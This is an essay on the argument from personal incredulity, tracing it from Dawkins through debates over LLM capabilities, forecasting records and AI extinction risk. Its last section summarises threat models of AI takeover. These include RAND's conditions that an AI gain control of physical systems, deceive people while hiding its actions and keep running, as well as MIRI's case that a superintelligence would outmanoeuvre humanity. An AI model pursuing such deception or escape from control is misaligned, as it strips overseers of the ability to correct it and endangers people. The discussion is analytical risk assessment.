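# The argument from personal incredulity in debates over AI capabilities and catastrophe

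## What the argument from personal incredulity is

The argument from personal incredulity is the inference that a claim is false because the person judging it cannot imagine how it could be true. The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins gave it that name in the 1980s, in a reply to religious doubts about Darwin. People on both sides of current disputes over artificial intelligence have reasoned this way.

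In *Good Design*, the second chapter of *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), Dawkins took his examples from *The Probability of God* by Hugh Montefiore, the Bishop of Birmingham. Montefiore accepted evolution but doubted that natural selection, in which inherited differences spread because they help organisms survive and breed, was enough to explain its course. Dawkins counted 35 remarks expressing such doubt in one chapter and quoted several, including "I cannot see how", "It is hard to understand" and "How could an organ so complex evolve?" He wrote that he felt like putting "Speak for yourself" in the margin whenever he read one.

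One of Bishop Montefiore's puzzles was the polar bear's white coat. He reasoned that if polar bears dominate the Arctic, they don't need camouflage. But hiding also helps hunters. Polar bears stalk seals resting on the ice, and a seal escapes if it sees the bear from far enough away. Dawkins rewrote the bishop's remark as a confession that a man trained in classics and theology, sitting in his study, had so far failed to think of a reason for the white coat. He admitted that this example was almost too easy, but his main point did not depend on it. A feature of an animal may have an explanation even if the world's foremost authority cannot give one.

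Dawkins's wording hardened over the years. In 1986 he called the argument from personal incredulity "an extremely weak argument" and noted that Darwin had thought so too. In *River Out of Eden* (1995) he called it a fallacy and, in the passage as reproduced by the quotation site Quotewise, told readers never to take seriously anyone who uses it. A weak argument, unlike a fallacy, should still sway a reasonable person a little. The earlier verdict is the better one, but showing why takes some arithmetic.

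In 1986 Dawkins also distinguished incredulity from a better kind of argument. Montefiore had quoted C. E. Raven on the cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests and whose chick then throws out the host's young. Raven argued that each of these habits is useless without the others, so all of them must have appeared together, against astronomical odds. Dawkins thought this more respectable than "sheer, naked incredulity", because calculating a thing's improbability is the right way to assess it. But he thought Raven had calculated it wrongly, and he could dispute the premises only because Raven had supplied some. Dawkins replied that selection is not random and that a partial version of a complex adaptation can be useful, as half an eye is useful for noticing which way a predator is moving.

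The words "I cannot see how" can introduce different kinds of argument. Of the sixteen phrases Dawkins lists from Montefiore's chapter, only one contains the word "impossible", and most express difficulty. A man who says he does not find it easy to see how the eye evolved is reporting his own difficulty, probably truthfully. His error would be to conclude from this that the eye did not evolve that way.

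Replies to incredulity have limits too. In *Reflections on Dawkins' The Blind Watchmaker*, an unpublished response, the philosopher Dallas Willard agreed that the argument Dawkins attributed to Montefiore was weak, but objected that Dawkins then moved from saying the eye could have come about through a long series of tiny changes to saying that it did. This seems right as a point of logic. Describing how something could happen answers the objection that there is no way it could, but the evidence that it did happen has to come from elsewhere. The burden of proof, meaning the duty to supply reasons for a claim before others need to accept it, stays with whoever makes the claim, so it is reasonable for someone who doesn't see how the claim could be true to ask to be shown.

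### The two forms and similar fallacies

The argument comes in two forms. The first is "I cannot imagine how this could be true, so it is false". For example, someone watches a video of a woman memorising a shuffled pack of cards in under a minute, cannot imagine how anybody could do it, and concludes that the video is fake. The second is "I cannot imagine how this could be false, so it is true". For example, a man on a train cannot imagine how he could have left his front door unlocked, since he always locks it, and concludes that it is locked.

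The two forms are logically the same inference, since failing to imagine how a claim could be false is failing to imagine how its denial could be true. But the second form is easier to miss, because the disbeliever in the card trick sounds like a sceptic, while the man on the train merely sounds sure of himself.

Several other bad arguments resemble the argument from personal incredulity. The argument from ignorance is the wider inference that a claim is false because nobody has proved it, or true because nobody has disproved it, and it need not involve what anyone can imagine. The appeal to ridicule makes an opposing view look silly, often by distorting it, and treats that as a refutation. The appeal to the stone dismisses a view as absurd without giving any reason, not even that the speaker can't imagine it being true. The name comes from Samuel Johnson's kicking a stone to refute Bishop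 Berkeley's denial of matter.

An argument can fit any of these labels and still have a true conclusion. The video may well be a fake, and the door is very probably locked. It is also a fallacy to conclude that the opposite of a claim is true because someone argued for the claim from incredulity.

### Why the inference tempts people

Dawkins traced disbelief in the evolution of complex organs to the bad intuitive arithmetic that Raven relied on and to people's lack of feel for long stretches of time. To illustrate those stretches, he let a single walking pace stand for the whole period in which breeders turned wolves into Pekinese and Saint Bernards. On that scale, the earliest fossils of upright-walking human ancestors lie about two miles away, and the start of evolution on Earth is as far off as Baghdad is from London. In *River Out of Eden* he later cited a mathematical model by the Swedish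 scientists Dan Nilsson and Susanne Pelger, in which an eye evolved in too short a time for geologists to measure.

Experts are also tempted to reject what they find hard to imagine. Dawkins retells a story from the zoologist Donald Griffin, who with Robert Galambos told a conference in 1940 that bats find their way by echoes. One distinguished scientist was so indignant that he seized Galambos by the shoulders and shook him. Sonar and radar were still military secrets, and most people found the idea that a bat might do something similar repugnant as well as implausible. Dawkins argues that the mathematics needed to explain vision is just as hard, yet nobody has trouble believing that small animals can see, because we can see but can't echolocate. How easily people can imagine something depends heavily on what they already do or know.

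Psychologists have a more general account in the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. A person guessing whether a politician will lose an election, for instance, may think of ways he could lose support. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) named the heuristic in *Availability* and studied it in a series of experiments with 877 people. They found that ease of recall generally matched real frequency, but that other things also affected it and led people into systematic errors. In familiar matters, "I can't picture it" is often a fair sign that a thing is rare, which is presumably why people still trust the feeling in matters where they have no experience.

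Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the American presidential election of 1976, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory rated it as more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did, though the instruction gave neither group any news about the campaign. Carroll then asked 93 undergraduates to imagine a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season more often predicted that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game. In both experiments, some participants also had to explain the event they imagined. This made no further difference, so imagining the outcome seems to have been enough.

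The effect did not appear when the students predicted the football team's record of wins and losses. The election result is a difference between people who imagined one outcome and people who imagined the other, so it doesn't show how far either group moved from where it started.

Carroll's students also had an easy task, since anyone can picture a candidate winning, whereas incredulity concerns things that are hard to imagine. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues tested the harder case in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985) by varying how easily people could picture a disease's symptoms. Most of us can imagine a headache, for example, but an inflamed liver is harder. Some participants only read about the symptoms, while others also tried to imagine having them. When the symptoms were easy to picture, those who imagined them thought they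 were more likely to catch the disease than those who only read about them. When the symptoms were hard to picture, trying to imagine them made the disease seem less likely.

That reversal is a small example of the argument from personal incredulity. The difficulty of picturing a symptom has no obvious bearing on anyone's chance of infection, but people who struggled to picture the symptoms lowered their estimates. The effect can also extend to behavior, at least when imagining something makes it seem more likely. Sherman and colleagues describe earlier work in which homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it.

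### Whether a failure to imagine is evidence

A failure to imagine how something could be true can give some information about whether it is true. Reference works on fallacies commonly say it gives none, but a short calculation shows where that claim goes wrong.

Suppose the question is whether there is some path by which a thing could happen. Somebody makes a real attempt to find one and comes back with nothing, which will be called a failed search. Four quantities matter:

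- p is the prior probability, meaning how likely it was before the search that a path exists.
- d is the detection rate, the chance that the searcher would find a workable path if one existed.
- f is the false-alarm rate, the chance that the searcher would believe they had found a path when none existed.
- The quantity we want is the probability that a path exists after all, given that the search failed.

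If a path exists, the search fails with probability 1 − d. If there is no path, the searcher correctly reports nothing with probability 1 − f. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

Probability of a path after a failed search = (1 − d)p / [(1 − d)p + (1 − f)(1 − p)]

The numerator is the chance that a path exists and the searcher missed it. The denominator adds to this the chance that no path exists and the searcher found none, which gives the total chance that the searcher found no path.

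Suppose that a path exists in 100 of 200 questions, so that p is 50%, and that the searcher never raises a false alarm, so that f is zero. A searcher with a detection rate of 90% will miss 10 of the 100 real paths and correctly report nothing in the 100 empty cases. That makes 110 failed searches, of which 10, or about 9%, missed a path. A searcher with a detection rate of 10% will miss 90 real paths, so 90 of 190 failed searches, or about 47%, missed a path. Both searchers could honestly say "I looked and I cannot see how it could happen", but the remark should lower a listener's probability that a path exists from 50% to about 9% if it comes from the first searcher, and only to about 47% if it comes from the second.

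| Prior (p) | Detection rate (d) | False-alarm rate (f) | Probability of a path after a failed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0% | about 9% |
| 50% | 10% | 0% | about 47% |
| 50% | 90% | 30% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| 99% | 90% | 0% | about 91% |

False alarms weaken the evidence from an empty-handed search, because a searcher who often sees paths that are not there will come back empty-handed less often when there is nothing to find. We learn nothing from the search only when d equals f, meaning the searcher is as likely to report a path where none exists as where one does. The two factors then cancel, and the probability stays at p.

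For a person who never looked, d and f are both zero, so he fits that description and the textbook claim is correct about him. Montefiore's argument about polar bears comes close, if Dawkins is right that the bishop was thinking off the top of his head. Dawkins remarked in 1995 that this kind of disbelief has "time and again" come before an embarrassment, which can also be read as a claim about d. If people who could not see how some organ evolved have repeatedly turned out to be wrong, their detection rate was low, and the next such report deserves little weight. The rate in a given case depends on factors such as how well the searcher knows the subject.

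The last row of the table is relevant to the biologists' side of the dispute. Someone with strong independent grounds for thinking that a path exists can reasonably still be 91% confident of it after a very good searcher fails to find one. The incredulous party may start from a much lower prior and treat the same failure as nearly decisive. The two can agree on everything about the search and still disagree about whether a path exists, and arguing over who lacks imagination will not resolve that disagreement.

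Even a good searcher's failure to find a path does not justify the original inference, "I cannot imagine how, so it is false". If the prior probability of a path is above zero, a failed search lowers it to zero only if d, the chance that the searcher would find an existing path, is 100%.

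## Disbelief about what AI can do

Long before any machine could hold a conversation, people were listing things they said no machine could ever do. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) proposed judging machines by whether their typed answers could pass for a person's. It also gave a selection of these supposed impossibilities: have a sense of humour, learn from experience, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream, do something really new. Turing remarked that people usually offered no support for such claims.

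Turing suspected that people who said machines could never do certain things were reasoning by induction without noticing it. A man sees thousands of machines in his life. They are ugly, and each does one narrow job and is useless for a slightly different one, so he concludes that all machines must be like that. Turing compared him to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. Many of the limits the man had noticed came from small storage capacity, which engineers were already increasing.

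Weak induction is still better than a bare failure to imagine. An English child who concludes that everyone speaks English will be right about nearly everyone he meets this week. Someone who has seen thousands of machines knows something about the next one, though less the more it differs from the others. Turing gave such experience too little weight when he called the statistical evidence for telepathy "overwhelming" in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", although he saw that it conflicted with ordinary physics and wished he could discredit it. That evidence did not hold up, and a lifetime of never meeting a telepath would have been a better guide.

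Turing also discussed Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer had no pretensions to originate anything. Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she had no evidence that the machine could do this, which is different from having evidence that it couldn't. Turing thought that philosophers and mathematicians easily assume that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. People make the same assumption today when they say that a chatbot "only predicts the next word" and think this settles what it can do.

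### The sceptics' arguments

Modern doubts mostly concern large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn first by predicting text. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorted the doubts by the kind of limit each would require. Someone who thinks that LLMs cannot produce language at a human level might mean any of five things:

- The task is uncomputable, so no ordinary computer could do it however long it ran. Some critics infer this from Gödel's theorems on the limits of formal systems.
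- The task is intractable, meaning that a computer could do it in principle but would take hopelessly long.
- The ability is unlearnable. A suitable program could exist, but no feasible amount of data would lead an LLM to it.
- The ability is unrepresentable, because an LLM has no room for it. Critics who liken LLMs to older programs that choose each word from the last few are saying this, and those older programs indeed cannot add two arbitrary whole numbers.
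- The claim rests on a category error, because human language is not a computational process at all.

Guerzhoy found that surprisingly many arguments reduce to claims about what AI systems can learn, including some that sound stronger. For example, critics often say that LLMs lack a model of the world. Mathematicians have shown that large neural networks can represent a very wide range of functions, so the question is whether training on text would produce such a model.

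The sceptics' best argument is about learning. People learn to speak while handling objects and dealing with each other, and they seldom write down what everybody already knows. Some patterns also can't be learned from any feasible amount of data. A system that learns mostly from text may therefore miss much of what people know, however fluent it becomes, and sceptics expect it to fail on problems unlike those it trained on.

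In 2024, Iris van Rooij and colleagues went further and published what they presented as a proof that LLM-like systems cannot learn human-level intelligence. Guerzhoy replied that they had instead proved that, under standard assumptions, such systems cannot learn some functions. Whether human language is among those functions remains open. He could find the gap because they had written out their steps, much as Dawkins could answer Raven's arithmetic about the cuckoo.

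He also replies to critics who appeal to intractability. Physical processes on Earth produced people, who talk. If producing talkers were intractable, then either an exponentially unlikely accident happened here or computer scientists are wrong in their widespread belief that P ≠ NP, roughly that some problems are far harder to solve than to check. This reply works well against anyone who thinks no physical process could produce a talker in reasonable time, but less well against someone who thinks reading text won't produce one, since evolution had bodies, a planet and a few billion years.

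Guerzhoy judges that none of the arguments is close to proof. The obstacle is usually that cognitive science cannot yet specify the human ability precisely, or that the available theorems cover the worst case rather than the typical one. Lack of proof is no reason to dismiss the arguments, since hardly anything outside mathematics is proved. Concluding that a limit does not exist because it is unproved would be an argument from ignorance.

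The taxonomy also helps distinguish an argument from an intuition. Suppose somebody cannot see how a text predictor could ever reason. If she thinks the necessary information is missing from the text, she has an argument that others can check. If she can't say what kind of limit she has in mind but remains just as confident, she is relying on incredulity.

### Three claims and their outcomes

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave GPT-2, an early LLM from OpenAI, the words "Three plus five equals" and got wrong continuations. In an appendix to *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), they argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model, meaning one that learns from text alone. GPT-3, which OpenAI described the same year, had also learned only from text, and it could add two-digit numbers when its prompt included a few examples. Success at arithmetic cannot settle Bender and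 Koller's larger thesis, that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone.

In a podcast interview with Lex Fridman in January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that pushing a table also moves the object on it. He believed that no text in the world explains this. By early 2023, chatbots were answering such questions easily. His inference was reasonable, since a model can't learn what its data leave out, but his premise was false. A reader can piece the fact together from stories about trays, ships and spilled coffee, even if no sentence states it. LeCun could not think of a text that would teach the lesson and concluded that there was none, which is the argument from personal incredulity applied to the training data rather than directly to the model's abilities.

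In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus drew on an Apple study of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Anthropic's model Claude solved the seven-disc version less than 80% of the time and almost never solved the eight-disc version. Supplying the algorithm did not help. Marcus concluded that the chances of models like Claude or OpenAI's o3 reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, "seem truly remote".

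With eight discs, the puzzle takes at least 255 moves, and a single mistake counts as failure. A model that got each move right 99.8% of the time would still fail about 40% of its attempts, though this alone would not explain the collapse between seven discs and eight. On longer versions, models sometimes called the task tedious and gave the general algorithm instead of listing every move. Marcus conceded that many people also fail with eight discs, but argued that AGI ought to combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability. That is a reasonable thing to want from a machine, but it is a higher standard than human intelligence, and failing it is weak evidence about whether a system can reason.

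*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, how that capacity shows on a given occasion. A child who understands that other people can hold false beliefs may still fail a test of that understanding because the wording confused her. Marcus's evidence was real, and it counted against trusting those models with long mechanical tasks, but it was much too weak to show that the chances of AGI were remote.

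These three cases don't show how often sceptics are wrong. A claim that AI will never do something can be refuted at any time but never confirmed, so any list of settled "never" claims will consist of mistakes, no matter how many of the unsettled ones are correct.

### The forecasting record

Forecasts with probabilities are a fairer test, because they can count against both belief and disbelief. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered predictions from 169 people, including experts on the topics and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting events). The organisers scored the 38 questions with known answers in 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

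| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The four results are not four independent mistakes, because they all reflect rapid progress in one technology. But the forecasters overestimated progress in removing carbon dioxide from the air, which suggests they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The experts' median forecast for 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes a year, while the actual figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend on each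 question, which is relevant when a trend points to an outcome that is hard to imagine.

Forecasters were surprised again on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. He wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and it ran to 17 million lines. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified that the proof was correct, after several independently written checkers had accepted it and two further tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement.

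Few people had expected an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis so soon. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently guessed that one might come in 2050. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a proof in about 2035, but warns that some of them had probably not updated their forecasts for a while. Claude, asked for the chance of success within 40 days, answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. It later recognised that its biggest error was overlooking that someone might be asking because a proof already existed.

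Yet most of these forecasters weren't incredulous, since they could imagine AI solving the problem and only thought it would take longer. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars in 2000. AI had already settled another, on the equations of fluid flow, in September, as Quanta Magazine reported in *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Superforecasters then gave a 10% chance that any further one would be settled by the end of the year, according to Williams. That was bold by historical standards, since mathematicians had settled only one of the seven between 2000 and that summer. A year earlier, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, had found that the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving or substantially helping to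 solve a Millennium problem by 2040.

Tao also had a reason for thinking the problem was hard. He had said in March that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Alpöge's account suggests that Tao was right and that AI could supply some of what was needed. In that account, Alpöge worked out the setting in which to combine two ideas, and Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

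### Uneven abilities

Models that help prove the Riemann hypothesis still fail at questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and close variants of a question, their average fell to 85.8%. Wrong answers about images made up 73% of the errors. The researchers chose questions partly for how surprising a failure would be, so the results show that these failures exist but not how often they happen in ordinary use.

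Kelly and colleagues measured the gap between how much a model got right at least once and how much it got right every time. The gap ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the most consistent model to 80.1 for the least consistent. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text and symbols.

Human abilities tend to come in a familiar order. Anybody who can do research mathematics can count mugs, so we reasonably infer the easy skill from the hard one, and we doubt that someone who lacks the easy skill has the hard one. Neither inference is reliable for LLMs, which can prove a theorem and still miscount mugs. A sceptic who sees the miscounted mugs and cannot imagine the system doing serious mathematics is assuming that the human order applies, and so is an enthusiast who sees the proof and cannot imagine the system getting the mugs wrong.

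### Incredulity among enthusiasts

Enthusiasts use the second form of the argument from personal incredulity when they say, "I cannot imagine how an AI could do this without understanding, so it understands." The argument fails whenever there is an easier way to get the right answer that the speaker hasn't thought of.

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) tested four leading LLMs on questions about what one character believes that another believes, and so on, designed so that simpler reasoning would not give the right answer. The models' average accuracy fell from 73.5% on first-order questions, about a single character's belief, to 20% on fourth-order ones. Human volunteers, who could not reread the stories, got 6.7% of the fourth-order questions right, but 41.7% on comparison questions where simpler reasoning could help. Someone who saw only those better answers might have concluded that the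 volunteers were following four layers of belief, when many had probably found a shortcut.

A correct answer is evidence of understanding, and it is stronger evidence when the answer would be hard to produce without understanding. A model may have read the answer to a famous riddle, so getting it right is weak evidence. A long new proof that passes every check is strong evidence, at least of mathematical ability.

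Enthusiasts also make confident forecasts that fail. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a Toronto audience that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. He reasoned that a machine could learn from far more scans than any doctor, but reading scans is only part of a radiologist's work. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a scorecard of prominent predictions, marks his as missed. By September 2026 it had graded five forecasts and found one correct, that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. The other forecasts it marked as missed include Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the loudest predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about enthusiasts in general.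 Turing was also too optimistic when he expected a machine to do well at his own test by about 2000.

### Definitions that exclude machines

Some critics accept that a model can do everything it appears to do, but deny that any of it is intelligence. In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro accuses them of defining intelligence so that machines cannot qualify. He compares this to the treatment of Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved woman in Boston whose poems were so accomplished that printers refused to believe she had written them. Eighteen prominent citizens examined her in 1772 and attested that she had. Thomas Jefferson still dismissed the poems as "below the dignity of criticism". Gilestro compares only the form of the reasoning, in which no performance could have counted as evidence, and stresses that the moral situations are not comparable.

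Turing had met a similar reaction. He wrote that describing how a machine might do one of the supposedly impossible things would not make much of an impression, because people thought any mechanical method was "really rather base".

Gilestro is right to object to critics who will accept no performance as evidence. He asks only that good performance count as evidence, not proof, and he leaves consciousness aside. But he too quickly dismisses the common objection that test questions have leaked into a model's training data. He answers that nobody discounts an expert's knowledge because it came from books. That is true, but we do discount an exam mark when the student saw the paper beforehand. Whether a model has seen the answers is a factual question that can be settled by testing it on new problems. His definition of intelligence as flexible success at goals in new situations is also a choice.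 Someone who defines the word differently may be making a different claim, and should then say what would show it to be false.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede hold that a mathematical proof should be something people can share and understand, so that anyone with the training could in principle work through it without trusting anybody else. A proof that runs to seventeen million lines of Lean doesn't meet that standard. Their objection might look like a case of the trap. A critic who had said that AI would never prove the Riemann hypothesis, and now said this isn't really a proof, would be moving the standard.

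De Toffoli and Duede are making a separate claim, about what mathematicians want from a proof. It would apply equally to 17 million lines that a person had typed, and mathematicians made much the same complaint in the 1970s, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. The claim doesn't dispute the truth of the Riemann hypothesis or AI's part in establishing it, so "empty triumph" overstates the case. Knowing for certain that a 167-year-old conjecture is true is valuable even before anyone understands why. An AI system could also meet their standard. Alpöge expects mathematicians to simplify the argument massively, and if an AI system wrote a version that they could follow, De Toffoli and Duede's objection would no longer apply.

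## Disbelief about catastrophe and about survival

Disbelief also appears on both sides of the dispute over whether AI could cause human extinction. Doubters say they cannot see how AI would kill everyone, while pessimists say they cannot see how anyone will stop a sufficiently powerful AI from doing so.

### Doubters who ask how

In spring 2023, many leading AI scientists signed a statement calling the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority. A week later Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's deep learning team, replied in *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* (2023): "I don't understand how it can lead to human extinction." An argument from personal incredulity could begin that way, but Ng drew no conclusion from not understanding. He respected some of the signers, thought he had a duty to keep an open mind, and said he would ask them.

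In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* (2023), Ng described the answers he got when he asked people how AI could cause a catastrophe. Some worried that a bad actor would use AI to make a biological weapon. Others thought an AI system might wipe people out unintentionally, as people have done to other species. He found these answers "frustratingly vague and nonspecific" and thought they amounted to saying "it could happen". He wrote that he couldn't prove these things wouldn't happen, but that he also couldn't prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to come and destroy us.

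Ng was right that people who predict extinction should explain how it would happen. But he then called the fears "overblown" and accused some charities of raising money to fight "phantoms". Concluding that the dangers are phantoms because the answers were vague is an argument from ignorance. His comparison with aliens doesn't fix the argument, because companies are openly trying to build AI that surpasses people, and nobody has comparable evidence that aliens are listening to our radio.

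In June he had mentioned a better reason for doubt, which he credited to the investor Marc Andreessen. New technologies regularly set off panics, and people once feared that elevators would cause brain fever. That track record should count as some evidence against catastrophe, but it could never include an extinction, because no one would be left to record it.

Gary Marcus made a similar demand in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (2026), Marcus supposed for the sake of argument that machines were superintelligent (far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task), wanted to take over, and could not be unplugged. He argued that somebody would still have to explain how this led to the death of every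 human being, and said he had "never, ever seen anyone from that world" do so with any sophistication. The best attempt he knew of was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, but he found its explanation of this step weak. He added that people from that world seem to know nothing about how war works.

Marcus told readers they needn't worry about extinction by 2030, and his subtitle refers to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies". The lack of a good account of how extinction would happen can't justify the word "absurd". He has separate grounds for his claim about 2030, because he thinks machines are not yet superintelligent and won't try to take over any time soon. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* quotes another post in which he said he disagreed with Coxon "around timing". His reassurance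 therefore depends largely on a forecast of AI progress and offers little to a reader who expects faster progress.

Other doubters have asked what exactly the danger is supposed to be. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, breaks risk into a hazard, the value exposed to it, and how vulnerable that value is. He grants that the value exposed, at most every human life from some date onward, is enormous, but objects that "AI" is too imprecise a name for a hazard. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives him some support, since its answer to "how exactly?" is hardly more specific than what Ng heard three years earlier. It says that people might turn AI into a weapon or lose control of it, and that it might then attack infrastructure or help someone make a biological weapon.

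A doubter can also reject one route to extinction and wrongly think he has ruled out all of them. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks many people dismiss the whole risk because they find it implausible that a superintelligence would escape human control. But very capable AI would also make dangerous technologies easier for people to build.

### The RAND study

RAND is a good place to look for a better scenario if the trouble with existing ones is that their writers know too little about war. It is an American research organisation best known for its cold war work on nuclear strategy. In May 2025 three of its researchers, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, published the report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*.

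In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that he and his colleagues started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario "in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". People seemed too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered for AI to kill them all. This was a good hypothesis to test, since a single convincing scenario would refute it.

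The team took three familiar threats and worked out what an AI would have to do to kill everyone with each. The collapse of civilisation didn't count as long as some people survived. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, leaving aside whether it would try.

- **Nuclear war.** They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. The death toll would be enormous, but some people would survive.
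- **Engineered disease.** They could not establish that this was a likely route to extinction, but they could not rule it out. Some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find a way to reach them.
- **Deliberate heating of the planet.** The report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". However, the team was unsure what AI would contribute to it.

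The team concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it had extinction as an objective, gained control of the relevant physical systems, persuaded or deceived people while hiding what it was doing, and kept running after the people who maintained it were gone. They also thought it plausible that somebody could build an AI that met all four conditions, perhaps unintentionally. Vermeer concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible. He opposed halting AI development because he thought people would lose too many benefits to avoid a very uncertain catastrophe.

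The RAND researchers shared Ng's doubts, but they tried to prove themselves wrong and partly succeeded. They met some of Marcus's demand by describing what killing everyone would physically require. They said much less about how an AI would acquire the four capabilities, which is what most of the disagreement is about.

Critics replied that the study had set the AI an unnecessarily hard task, because conquerors seldom need to kill everybody. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of about nine million people, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed roughly a thousand. An AI that had already taken control could kill the remaining people slowly, by whatever means it liked. The criticism is fair, because a ruler whom people already obey has less need for secrecy and can order them to build whatever it needs to do without them. But someone still has to explain how the AI would take control,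 and the Dutch example doesn't help with this because the German army was already in the country when the Dutch surrendered.

### Predicting a defeat without predicting the moves

The same critics objected that a superintelligence would not be limited to three methods human researchers had thought of. Pessimists often go further and say they don't need to describe a method at all.

*The Problem* is a 2025 article by Rob Bensinger and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence. It uses chess to argue that people can be confident of an outcome without knowing how it will come about. A novice playing Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, can be almost certain that she will lose, even though she can't say how. If she could foresee the winning moves, she would try to prevent them. The article quotes Stuart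 Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, who describes the world as "a larger chess board" on which machines may one day make better moves than we do.

The chess analogy is a good answer to anyone who thinks a prediction is worthless without the details. But the novice has strong grounds for predicting that she will lose to Stockfish, because it has beaten far better players, the rules are fixed, and both sides start with the same pieces. Nobody has seen a superintelligence compete with humanity. Humanity would also start with nearly all the pieces, and even Stockfish cannot win with only a king.

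MIRI argues that the starting position would not save us. The real world offers far more possible moves than a chessboard, so it is harder to defend. MIRI also asks readers to picture, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than we do. They would do almost two hundred years of thinking every week, and their technology could soon be as far ahead of ours as a modern army's is ahead of an eleventh-century army's. The article concedes that the need to run experiments would slow them down, just as a car that was a hundred times faster wouldn't let you do your shopping a hundred times faster. How much it would slow them down is a large part of the question, because an AI that starts without factories, soldiers or hands has to get them somehow.

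The chess argument could also excuse almost any claim from testing. Someone could use it to claim that a superintelligence will bring world peace by means no human can foresee. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this objection to Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three have a stake in the answer because they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They ask for a theory that makes predictions about the systems we already have, and agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for evidence of an existing hostile superintelligence. They compare a pessimist without such a theory to someone who suspects that a colleague's homemade cookies are poisoned because a poisoner would also bring cookies.

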